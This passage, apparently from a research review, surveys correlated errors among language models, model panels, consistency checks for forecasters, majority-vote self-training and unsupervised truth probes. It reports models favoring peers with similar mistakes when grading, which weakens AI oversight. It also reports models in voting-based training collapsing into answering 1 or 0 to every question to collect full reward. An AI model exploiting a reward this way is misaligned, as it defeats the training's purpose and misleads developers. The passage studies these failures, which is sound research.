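Other studies suggest that errors overlap much more than 9.6%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions and measured how often two models picked the same wrong option when both were wrong. Ding made the same comparison between GPT-4.1 and the Claude models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar figure for legal questions.

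| Study | Models | Same wrong answer when both were wrong | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, four options | 71 models | 60% | 33% |
| Kim and colleagues, usually ten options | 349 models | 42% | 13% |
| Ding | GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71% (10 of 14) | 38% |
| Ding | GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 | 50% (6 of 12) | 27% |
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* | All models that failed a question | 87% | Not reported |

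These figures are compatible with the 9.6% because they leave out every question the second model got right. Suppose one model answers 100 questions wrongly and a second model gets 60 of those right. If their wrong answers match on 60% of the other 40, they agree on 24 wrong answers, and comparing them exposes the other 76. Tan and colleagues also used a stricter standard, since the second model had to give the same wrong answer every time. Their questions also had no fixed options, so more wrong answers were possible. As with the two witnesses, agreement is better evidence when there are more possible wrong answers.

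More worryingly, Kim and colleagues found that better models had more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies and had different designs. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure of similarity. They also had models grade one another's answers without access to the correct ones, and the graders favored models that made mistakes similar to their own. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model had done better on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). As models improve, people will find it harder to spot the mistakes themselves, so they are likely to rely more on AI graders.

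#### What is a panel of models worth?

Adding more models helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes, where k is the number of models and r is the correlation:

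k / (1 + (k − 1)r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with roughly 68% for a typical model alone, so agreement was some evidence that an answer was correct. But nine independent judges as accurate as a typical model would have been right 99.99% of the time when they agreed. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as correct, so some of the models' shared errors may be reasonable disagreements with that majority.

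A vote among models can even be less accurate than the best model. On the Colombian law questions, the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but without knowing the answers, nobody could tell which model to trust. Models' errors also overlap in forecasting, where *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

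*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), the study with the newest models, tested 67, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%). On a version of GPQA Diamond without answer options, every model tested failed the same 12.7% of questions. Voting cannot produce the right answer to a question that every model gets wrong. However, the models may have given different wrong answers, and comparing those would have shown that at least some were wrong. A faulty answer key could also explain some of these cases.

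#### Combining a second model with contradiction checks

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, worked out what determines how often two models accept the same false statement. If the models accept false statements at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between these errors is ρ, the share of false statements that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

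The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from making similar mistakes. If each model accepts 20% of false statements and the correlation is 0.36, about 10% of false statements will pass both models. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this only to about 8%, while halving each model's error rate at the original correlation lowers it to about 4%. A more accurate second model can therefore be a better choice than one whose mistakes are less correlated with the first model's.

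Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families instead of the same family reduced the correlation between them from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. On average, disagreement between paired models exposed only about 40% of the more accurate model's errors.

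They then added a contradiction check. Each model judged pairs of statements in which exactly one was true. In one pair, the statements were that 61 is below 72 and that 61 is above 72. If two models both accept both statements, they must share an error. Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false statement in ten of them. If both also accept the true statement in six of those ten, the check proves that they share an error in at least 6% of pairs.

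Some models tend to answer yes to everything, which makes contradictions unusually common. After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for this, the check caught between 30% and 78% of the false statements that two models' written answers both accepted, depending on the type of question. For the rest, at least one model also rejected the corresponding true statement. If both models answer that 61 is larger than 72 and not smaller, they agree with each other and neither contradicts itself, so the check finds no error.

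## Are more consistent experts and forecasting models also more accurate?

A contradiction shows that a source has made at least one mistake. Consistency might also help people choose between sources. Suppose two forecasters predict events in 2030, and one contradicts herself twice as often as the other. Nobody can check the predictions yet, so it would be useful to know whether the more consistent forecaster is also likely to be more accurate.

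Wrong answers can also be consistent, so logic alone can't show whether more consistent experts and models are more accurate. Researchers study the question on tasks where they know the answers, and hope the results carry over to tasks where they don't.

### Consistency as a sign of expertise

Some expert judgments, such as the grade for an essay or the sentence for a burglary, can't be checked against a correct answer. The psychologist Hillel Einhorn argued in 1974 that experts who make such judgments should at least be consistent, which means judging similar cases alike. Many are inconsistent. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) describes a study in which 27 family doctors estimated the probability of heart failure in 45 written cases, five of which appeared twice. In 38% of the repeated cases, a doctor's two estimates differed by more than 10 percentage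 points.

Consistency alone is easy to achieve, because a doctor could answer 50% every time. In 2003, the psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed an index that also rewards experts for telling different cases apart:

CWS = discrimination / inconsistency

Discrimination measures how much an expert's judgments vary between cases, and inconsistency how much they vary when the same case comes up again. If the expert judges each of n cases twice, the two parts are

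discrimination = 2 × Σ(case average − overall average)² / (n − 1)

inconsistency = Σ(judgment − case average)² / n

Suppose two doctors each assess the same three patients twice. Doctor A's estimates are 10% and 20% for the first patient, 40% and 50% for the second, and 70% and 80% for the third. Doctor B's are 35% and 45%, 40% and 50%, and 45% and 55%. Each doctor's two estimates for a patient always differ by 10 points, so both doctors have an inconsistency of 50. A's discrimination is 1,800 and B's is 50. Dividing discrimination by inconsistency gives A a score of 36 and B a score of 1. A doctor who always answers 50% has an undefined score, because both quantities are zero.

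Someone can still score high on the index by consistently judging the wrong thing. For example, a doctor who based every estimate on the patient's height would tell patients apart very consistently. Weiss and Shanteau therefore treated a high score as necessary but not sufficient for expertise.

In one test of the index, 12 experienced golfers putted toward a target from different distances. The index used only how far each ball rolled, not where the target was, yet its ranking of the golfers correlated at 0.68 with their ranking by accuracy. Among 20 students doing mental arithmetic, the correlation was 0.46. Both samples were small. Everyone also knew the goal of the task, so there was little risk of rewarding the wrong skill.

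Mellers and colleagues tested whether people already known to be accurate were also more consistent. They compared "superforecasters", the most accurate 2% of participants in a series of geopolitical forecasting tournaments, with ordinary forecasters and undergraduates. In one problem, 10 of every 1,000 people have HIV, and a test flags all 10 of them plus 40 people who don't. The chance that someone who tests positive has HIV is therefore 10/50, or 20%. Of the superforecasters, 78% gave this answer, compared with 49% of ordinary forecasters and 44% of undergraduates.

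However, such problems have known answers, so they test mathematical skill more than self-contradiction. Another test was closer to an internal consistency check. It measured whether forecasters assigned the same probability to a word such as "likely" in statements about different events. Superforecasters as a group did no better on it than the others. Some of the differences between the groups may arise because the superforecasters had worked in elite teams, while the ordinary forecasters had worked alone and without training in probability.

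Earlier studies by George Wright and others found no consistent link between people's accuracy and how well their judgments obeyed the rules of probability. Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, argue that these studies were too small and measured accuracy and consistency in different ways. Overestimates and underestimates added up in the accuracy measure but canceled out in the consistency measure, which could have hidden a real link.

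### Giving consistent people more weight

If consistent people are more accurate, an average that gives them more weight should beat a simple average. Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*. In one of their data sets, 58 psychology students estimated the probability that each of four related statements was true, for each of 60 topics. For example, the statements might be that Neil Armstrong was the first person on the moon, that he was not, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one of the two was.

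Armstrong and Aldrin cannot both have been first, so the probabilities for the two men should add up to the probability for "one of the two". Suppose a student answers 60% for Armstrong, 30% for Aldrin and 60% for either. The sum is 30 points too high. The smallest correction that makes the answers consistent moves each by 10 points, to 50%, 20% and 70%. The student's inconsistency, d, is the distance between the old and new answers:

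d = √(0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.17

One way to turn this into a weight is

weight = e^(−β × d)

where β controls how severely the formula penalizes inconsistency. If β is 10, this student has a weight of 0.18, compared with 1 for a perfectly consistent student.

Karvetski and colleagues improved on a simple average by up to 30%, partly by correcting each person's answers and partly by weighting them. Collins and colleagues reanalyzed the students' answers and isolated the effect of weighting by using corrected answers in both the simple and the weighted average. Weighting reduced the average error by up to 21.4%. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2011) applied the approach to nearly half a million probability estimates about the 2008 US presidential election from about 16,000 people, and weighting significantly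 improved accuracy there too.

Collins and colleagues also found that weighting helped more when related statements were far apart. Some students rated all the statements on a topic in a row, while others went through every other topic before returning to it. A student who knows that Armstrong was first will give consistent answers in either order. One who is guessing can easily make adjacent answers add up, but is unlikely to remember a guess from 60 questions ago.

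This explanation suggests that consistency shows who knows a particular answer, not who is reliable in general. For example, a student who answers consistently about the moon landing probably knows that topic but may know nothing about rivers. Collins and colleagues tested this by weighting students' answers on each topic by their consistency on the other 59 topics. The gains were small, and they almost disappeared when related statements appeared together.

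Consistency was a better guide to accuracy in a second task, where 2,858 people received statistics about two species of turtle and had to work out the missing probabilities. Bayes' rule gives the exact answers, so the same skill makes people both consistent and correct. Giving more consistent people more weight in the group average reduced its error by up to 38%. But four participants answered 50% to everything, which made them perfectly consistent and wrong by about 25 points on average. When groups were large and the penalty for inconsistency was severe, these people sometimes received so much weight that the group average became less accurate.

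### Do consistent models make better forecasts?

Researchers can ask language models far more related questions than they could ask a person. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) used this advantage to test whether consistency predicts accuracy.

They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70% scores 0.3² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

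Their main measure of inconsistency was arbitrage, the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6. If the model bought bets at those prices, a trader could charge it 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens and 60 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. The trader would collect $1.10 and pay out $1 whatever happened.

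At fixed prices, the trader could repeat this forever and make an unlimited profit. Paleka and colleagues therefore assumed that prices move as the trader bets, and that moving the price of a true statement from p to p′ earns ln p′ − ln p. The trader chooses new, consistent prices that give the same profit whether or not the event happens. For an event with probability p and a negation with probability q, that profit is

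V = −2 ln( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) )

If p and q add up to 1, V is zero. For 0.5 and 0.6, it is about 0.01, and Paleka and colleagues counted anything at or above this level as a failure. V penalizes the same discrepancy more heavily near 0 and 1. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.1, but V is about 0.057. The larger penalty makes sense because the first answer implies an 11% chance that the event won't happen, while the second implies only 1%.

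Their second measure, which they called frequentist, compares each inconsistency with the random variation expected from a forecaster who estimates probabilities by running a limited number of simulations.

#### Ten checks on two sets of questions

The first set contained 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. The second contained 1,000 questions that a language model wrote from news articles. All the questions were about events that happened after the models' training data ended, and their answers were known by late August 2024. Other prompts turned these questions into groups of related questions, and each forecaster answered every question separately.

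The forecasters were versions of GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, some prompted to reason step by step. Most answered 500 groups of questions for each check. Paleka and colleagues left out forecasters with Brier scores worse than 0.25, since including very weak ones would have made a correlation easier to find.

The table shows the correlation between each forecaster's average arbitrage score and its Brier score. A positive number means more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

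| Check | What must hold | Forecasting sites | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Rewording A does not change P(A) | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
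| Or | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B), and at most their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
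| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

With the frequentist measure, the combined correlations were higher, at 0.85 and 0.66. The conditional check predicted accuracy well on both sets of questions with both measures. Negation, the simplest check, predicted accuracy moderately well on one set, but on the other, greater consistency went with slightly lower accuracy.

#### How much do the correlations show?

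The main weakness is the small number of forecasters. The plots of the combined results show 14 forecasters for the forecasting sites and 12 for the news questions, all built from nine models. With 12 independent forecasters, the 95% confidence interval would be about −0.12 to 0.83 for a correlation of 0.49, and about −0.77 to 0.27 for a correlation of −0.36. The true uncertainty is greater because forecasters built from the same model are not independent. The correlation of 0.92 is also the highest of 40, so some of it is probably luck.

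A second issue is that better models may be more consistent and more accurate simply because they are better at most things. Paleka and colleagues compared consistency with the error rate on college subjects in MMLU, a general knowledge test. The error rate's correlation with the Brier score was 0.55 for the forecasting sites and 0.38 for the news questions. Consistency had a somewhat stronger correlation on both, but with so few models the difference could be due to chance.

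A model that gets more answers right will also look more consistent, because two correct answers to the same question must agree. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) makes this point about asking a model the same factual question in two languages. To separate consistency from accuracy, the paper compares methods while controlling for whether both answers, one or neither was correct.

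Consistency can help rank models by accuracy even if neither causes the other and both depend on capability. But the ranking works only if nothing else affects consistency. If a developer made a model more consistent without making it more capable, its consistency would no longer indicate its accuracy.

### Does the correlation hold for stronger models?

Nobody appears to have repeated the full comparison with the leading models of 2026. One difficulty is that strong models pass the simplest checks. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) tested whether models gave sensible probabilities to related outcomes of the same event. For example, Bitcoin cannot be more likely to end the year above $220,000 than above $200,000. Most models had excellent scores, so their scores differ too little to rank them well.

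Asking the questions separately makes the test harder, as it did for the students. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) did this with a forecaster built from GPT-5.1 and a news search tool. The sum of its probabilities for an event and its negation typically differed from 100% by about 22 percentage points (an average squared error of 0.047). Separate questions therefore still reveal plenty of inconsistency in a much stronger model than those Paleka and colleagues tested. But the paper tested only one forecaster, so its results can't show whether more consistent models are also more accurate.

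*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) compares a small model, Qwen3-8B, before and after training on forecasting questions. Average arbitrage fell by 67% on the consequence check and by 75% on the "and" check, but rose by 46% on negation. Someone who used only the negation check would have concluded that training made the model worse. Of the ten checks, negation also had the lowest correlation between arbitrage scores and Brier scores on the news questions, so it seems a poor way to rank forecasters by itself.

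### Does making forecasts consistent make them more accurate?

The arbitrage calculation can also correct inconsistent forecasts, because the trader's new prices are consistent and could replace the original probabilities. If those were 0.5 for an event and 0.6 for its negation, the new prices are about 0.45 and 0.55.

Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that does this automatically. It asks GPT-4o-mini the original question and related ones, calculates a consistent set of probabilities, and returns the new one for the original question. They tried the repair with the negation, paraphrase and expected evidence checks, applying it up to four times in a row.

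Repairing forecasts with one check made them more consistent on that check, and further rounds usually helped. Using negation and paraphrase together improved consistency on both. But the repair did not reliably improve consistency on other checks or accuracy, as measured by the Brier score.

The trader's prices are guaranteed to be better for the related questions taken together, but not for each question. Suppose the event in the example happens. The total squared error for the event and its negation falls from 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.61 to about 0.606, but the error for the original question rises from 0.25 to 0.30 because the forecast moved from 50% to 45%. If the event doesn't happen, the total falls from 0.41 to 0.404, and the error for the original question falls too. As with any contradiction, we can't tell from the two probabilities alone which one is closer to the truth.

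#### The forecaster who always answers 50%

Consistency can also improve without any gain in knowledge. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who answers 50% to every question. This forecaster passes all three checks they used for the repair: the negation check, since 0.5 + 0.5 = 1; the paraphrase check, since the answer never changes; and the expected evidence check, since 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5.

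It passes seven of the ten checks. It fails the "but" check because 0.5 is not 0.5 + 0.5, and the two conditional checks because multiplying 0.5 by itself gives a smaller number. Its arbitrage score on the conditional check is about 0.07, or seven times the threshold for failure.

The three checks that a know-nothing forecaster fails had the highest correlations with accuracy on the news questions. On the forecasting sites, the two conditional checks had the highest correlations, although the "but" check did poorly. Ten checks are too few to establish a rule, but a check that a know-nothing forecaster can pass seems less likely to identify good forecasters. Karvetski and colleagues had the same problem with students who answered 50% when they had no idea. They pass the negation check but fail the one for Armstrong and Aldrin, because 50% plus 50% does not equal 50%.

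#### Trying the repair on a stronger model

Yuan and colleagues compared several ways of repairing their GPT-5.1 forecaster on 1,587 questions from mid-2026. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to write related questions for each one. The table shows how each method changed the Brier score and two kinds of inconsistency: sets of probabilities that should add up to 1 but don't, and probabilities in the wrong order, such as a higher chance of winning an election by at least 5 points than by at least 1. Negative numbers are improvements.

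| Method | Brier score | Wrong totals | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest consistent probabilities | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Language model without special training | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Trained model that reads the forecaster's reasoning | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |

The first two methods removed every inconsistency, but one made the forecasts slightly more accurate and the other made them less accurate. Averaging ten answers to the same question left much more inconsistency but produced more accurate forecasts than either method.

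The best method used a small model that Yuan and colleagues had trained partly on the outcomes of earlier questions. The model read each forecast's probability and the evidence and reasoning behind it. When they removed the reasoning, the improvement in the Brier score fell from 9.3% to 2.7%, about the same improvement as they got by moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent probabilities. Most of the gain therefore depended on the reasoning, which can help show whether one of two contradictory forecasts has better evidence behind it.

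## What happens when a model is trained to be consistent?

Repairing a model's forecasts so that they agreed with each other did not reliably make them more accurate, but it left the model unchanged. A developer can also train the model to be consistent. This training doesn't require correct answers, so in principle it could improve a model even on questions that no person can answer.

### Training by majority vote

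In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, and training makes the answers that earn a reward more likely. Usually an answer earns a reward if it matches a known correct one. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, replaced the known answer with a vote:

1. Ask the model the same question many times. They used 32 answers per problem.
2. Find the most common final answer.
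3. Give a reward of 1 to every answer that matches it and 0 to the others.
4. Adjust the model to make the rewarded answers more likely, then repeat with more questions.

Suppose a model gives the right answer to one question with probability 0.6, so that answer usually wins the vote. On a second question, it gives the right answer with probability 0.3 and one particular wrong answer with probability 0.5, so the wrong answer usually wins. The model's average accuracy on the two questions is 45%.

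He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what happens next. If training fully optimizes for the current vote, with a penalty for moving far from the previous version of the model, the winning answer's probability changes from p to

p′ = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β is the strength of the penalty. The table assumes that e^(1/β) is 2.

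| Round | Question 1, right answer | Question 2, right answer | Question 2, winning wrong answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 30% | 50% | 45% |
| 1 | 75% | 20% | 67% | 47.5% |
| 2 | 86% | 12% | 80% | 48.9% |
| 3 | 92% | 7% | 89% | 49.5% |
| Limit | 100% | 0% | 100% | 50% |

Real training moves only part of the way in each round. But He and colleagues proved that the winning answer's probability approaches 100% as long as the same answer keeps winning and each round makes it more likely.

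Average accuracy rises by five points, but the model now always gets wrong a question that it used to get right 30% of the time. If it trains only on these two questions, the loss is permanent, because once all its answers to a question agree, they earn the same reward and training no longer changes them. The error is now self-consistent, so asking the question again cannot reveal it.

Similar losses occur in practice. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked individual mathematics problems while three small models trained on them. The models could already solve 44.5% of the problems. They learned to solve only 0.7% and got worse at 21.6%, and they rarely recovered on the problems they got worse at.

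The damage depended heavily on the model. On one set of 500 problems, Llama 3.2 3B got worse at 53.8% of them, but Qwen3-4B at only 0.8%. Lin and colleagues describe such problems as going from correct to incorrect, but that can't be true of all of Llama's. If it had ended up answering 53.8% of the problems incorrectly, its accuracy could be at most 46.2%, but they report 52.1%. Unless the two figures come from different points in training, Llama must have become less reliable on some of these problems while still solving them some of the time.

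A vote can also discard correct answers. *TRUER* (2026) reports that the right answer is often among the samples but loses the vote. *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) proposes giving more weight to answers that the model is confident in and reaches by similar reasoning. A correct minority answer can then win, but only if its advantage in confidence and similarity of reasoning outweighs the wrong answer's lead in votes.

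### How training collapses

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of mathematics problems and tested it on competition problems from outside those sets. At first, training by voting worked about as well as training with correct answers, and on two of the sets it essentially matched the best results of training with correct answers. On the hardest set, DAPO, which has 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward jumped.

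After 1,200 steps, the model answered 1 to every problem, along with some incoherent text. Asked how many positive perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5, it wrote "espionage" and then 1, when the right answer is 8. A model that always answers 1 is perfectly consistent, like the forecaster who always answers 50%, so it gets the full reward on every question.

The collapse can leave much of the model's ability intact. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Rahman, Shen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions by majority vote. One question at step 846 was how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water to reach a given concentration. The model correctly calculated 0.2 moles × 342 grams per mole = 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. On another question, it derived the right formula for the top speed of a wheel and again answered 0.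 Both responses earned the full reward because all the other responses to the same question also gave 0 as the final answer.

Comparing the reasoning with the final answer would have caught both errors. The reward depended only on whether final answers agreed, so it did not penalize the loss of any other kind of consistency.

Agreement can also rise faster than accuracy without a collapse. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30 competition problems and tested it on the same ones. The model's answers came to agree with each other much faster under voting than under training with correct answers, but voting raised accuracy only from 7.5% to 22.1%. Training with correct answers raised it to 62.7%, though some of that gain may be memorization.

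### Why wrong votes often do little harm

Training by voting often teaches a model to solve new problems, which it could not do if voting only strengthened whatever answer was already in the lead. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) explain this in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* by looking at many questions together instead of one at a time.

Each training step adds up the adjustments from a batch of questions and applies the total to the model. In a typical batch, a question's own adjustment accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it, so a wrong vote on that question has little effect by itself. The effect of wrong votes depends mainly on whether those in a batch push the model in the same direction.

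For example, suppose 256 questions each push the model 0.15 units toward better reasoning, for a total of about 38 units. Eighty of the votes are wrong, and each wrong vote adds a push of one unit in an unrelated direction. These pushes mostly cancel, leaving about √80, or 9 units. If all 80 pushed in the same direction, they would add up to 80 units, more than twice the useful push.

Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting the rewards of a model trained with correct answers. They reversed rewards either at random or only for the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones. They then compared the direction of the resulting update with the direction that uncorrupted rewards would have produced. A score of 1 means the same direction, 0 an unrelated one and −1 the opposite. Noise can push estimates slightly above 1.

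| Rewards | Share wrong | Direction score |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed at random | 20% | 1.01 |
| Reversed by length | 10% | 0.77 |
| Reversed by length | 20% | 0.29 |
| Reversed by length | 31% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |

When the same share of rewards was wrong, random errors did no harm but systematic errors ruined training. Majority voting scored about 1 on all five models measured, so its errors behaved like random ones.

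This also qualifies the two-question example. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base by majority vote and tested it on 134 difficult problems, almost all of them absent from its training data. Before training, the model's most common answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 steps, it was right on 13 of those 66 (20%), and only three of the other 68 had become wrong. Random variation between samples would have corrected about 7% of the wrong answers. Training on other questions can therefore correct a wrong majority answer, even though training on the question itself would reinforce it.

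But 20 steps is far fewer than the hundreds that preceded the collapses. Training with correct answers also did better in the end. It raised the accuracy of the model's most common answer on 500 problems from 74.7% to 84.5%, while voting raised it to 77.2%. Over nine steps, the errors from voting accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would, which suggests that they were slightly related.

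These results are compatible with the collapses. Answering 1 to everything is an error that many questions share. Once that answer starts winning votes, every question pushes the model in the same direction, so larger batches no longer help.

### What separates success from collapse?

The effect of training a model to be consistent depends most on what the model is like beforehand. Voting helps when the most common answer is usually right and the wrong answers differ from one another. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, only models with extra training in mathematics improved reliably under voting. Models whose reasoning often failed to support their answers did badly, even if their answers were varied.

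That weakness can be partly fixed. After Rahman and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on 43,500 mathematics problems with fully worked reasoning, majority voting improved the model. Training on the same problems with only the final solutions did not help unless the model had also been trained on a large amount of mathematical text, and even then it did not help under majority voting.

Whether a model collapses also depends on the training questions. When Shafayat and colleagues kept only the easiest third of DAPO, the model did not collapse during three passes through the data. They could select those problems without knowing the correct answers, by choosing the ones on which the model already agreed with itself most. In a study by He and colleagues, a small model stayed stable for 600 steps when it trained on 32 or 128 problems, but collapsed with 512 or more. Shafayat and colleagues' explanation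 is that a model soon agrees with itself on every problem in a small set, and then training stops changing it. A large set keeps producing new disagreements, which the model can easily remove by giving the same answer to every problem.

Training on a small set can be stable even when the votes are wrong. He et al. trained a model on 32 problems where nearly all the answers that won the vote were wrong, and it still improved on other problems. This fits Wilson et al.'s account, although one experiment is not much evidence.

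The votes can also come from the original model instead of the one in training, so that the target cannot drift toward a single answer. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiments, this made training more stable and gave similar results. But it may slow learning. Wilson and colleagues found that, at step 20 of training, votes from the original model supplied only 63% of the useful part of an update, compared with 98% for votes from the model in training.

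The simplest safeguard is to stop training early. Shafayat and colleagues found the best stopping point using correct answers to only 1% of the problems. Without any correct answers, a developer sees only that the reward is rising, which happens whether training is going well or badly. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, conclude more generally that rewards become easier to exploit as they depend less on independent evidence.

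### Searching for truth inside a model

A model may contain knowledge that its answers do not show, for instance because it has learned to imitate common mistakes. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) looks for that knowledge using a consistency condition. Its method, contrast-consistent search, examines the lists of numbers the model computes while reading text, called its internal activity, without changing the model.

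They turned each question into a pair of opposite statements, such as "Is a whale a fish? Yes" and "Is a whale a fish? No". They then trained a probe, a simple formula that converts the model's internal activity into a probability between 0 and 1. Before training it, they removed the average difference between the "Yes" and "No" versions from the activity, since the probe could otherwise just detect the last word.

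If the probe measures truth, its probabilities for the two statements should add up to 1. With p⁺ and p⁻ for these probabilities, the probe minimizes the average over all pairs of

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term penalizes contradictions. The second penalizes uncertain answers, and is needed because a probe that always gave 0.5 would make the first term zero. For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, L is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05. For 0.5 and 0.5, it is 0² + 0.5² = 0.25.

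The formula gives the same value if true and false are swapped, so someone still has to work out which end of the scale means "true". Apart from that, the method doesn't need to be given the correct answers. Across six models and ten sets of questions, it was about four percentage points more accurate on average than asking the models directly. It also stayed accurate when the prompt encouraged a model to give wrong answers.

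#### Why other features pass too

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, proved that truth is not the only thing that satisfies this condition. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, and let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it does not. Now define a probe by

p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h

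The first term of L is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. One of the two probabilities is always zero, so the second term is also zero. The probe therefore gets a perfect score by detecting whether the question mentions an animal, and a probe that detected the truth could not score better.

The proof allows any formula for the probe, but Burns and colleagues used a very simple one, which can find only properties that the model represents in a convenient form. Truth might be one of those few properties, so Farquhar, Varma and colleagues also ran experiments. When they added one of two irrelevant words, "Banana" or "Shed", to each prompt, the probe often learned to detect the word instead of the answer. When the prompt included the opinion of a character named Alice, the probe often learned to detect Alice's opinion.

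So the consistency condition rules out many probes but can't identify which one tracks truth. The method seems to find the most prominent feature that takes opposite values on a claim and its negation, and on Burns and colleagues' original questions that feature often matched the correct answer.

### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, used a richer kind of consistency. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, has a model label a set of examples, such as claims that may be true or false, and searches for the labels that fit together best. It scores a complete set of labels by

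U = α × P − I

P measures how well the labels predict one another. For each example, the method shows the model all the other labeled examples and takes the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the missing label. P is the sum of these logarithms. I is the number of logical contradictions, such as two different answers to the same arithmetic problem both labeled "correct". The constant α sets the balance between P and I.

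The search starts with a few random labels. It then repeatedly labels or relabels an example, fixes any contradictions this creates, and keeps the change if the score rises. Early on, it sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, which helps it escape a poor starting point. Finally, the developer trains the model on the resulting labels.

Both parts of the score are necessary. If every label were "correct", each would be easy to predict from the others, much as a model that always answers 1 is consistent. But two different answers to one arithmetic problem cannot both be correct, so the contradiction count penalizes labeling them all "correct".

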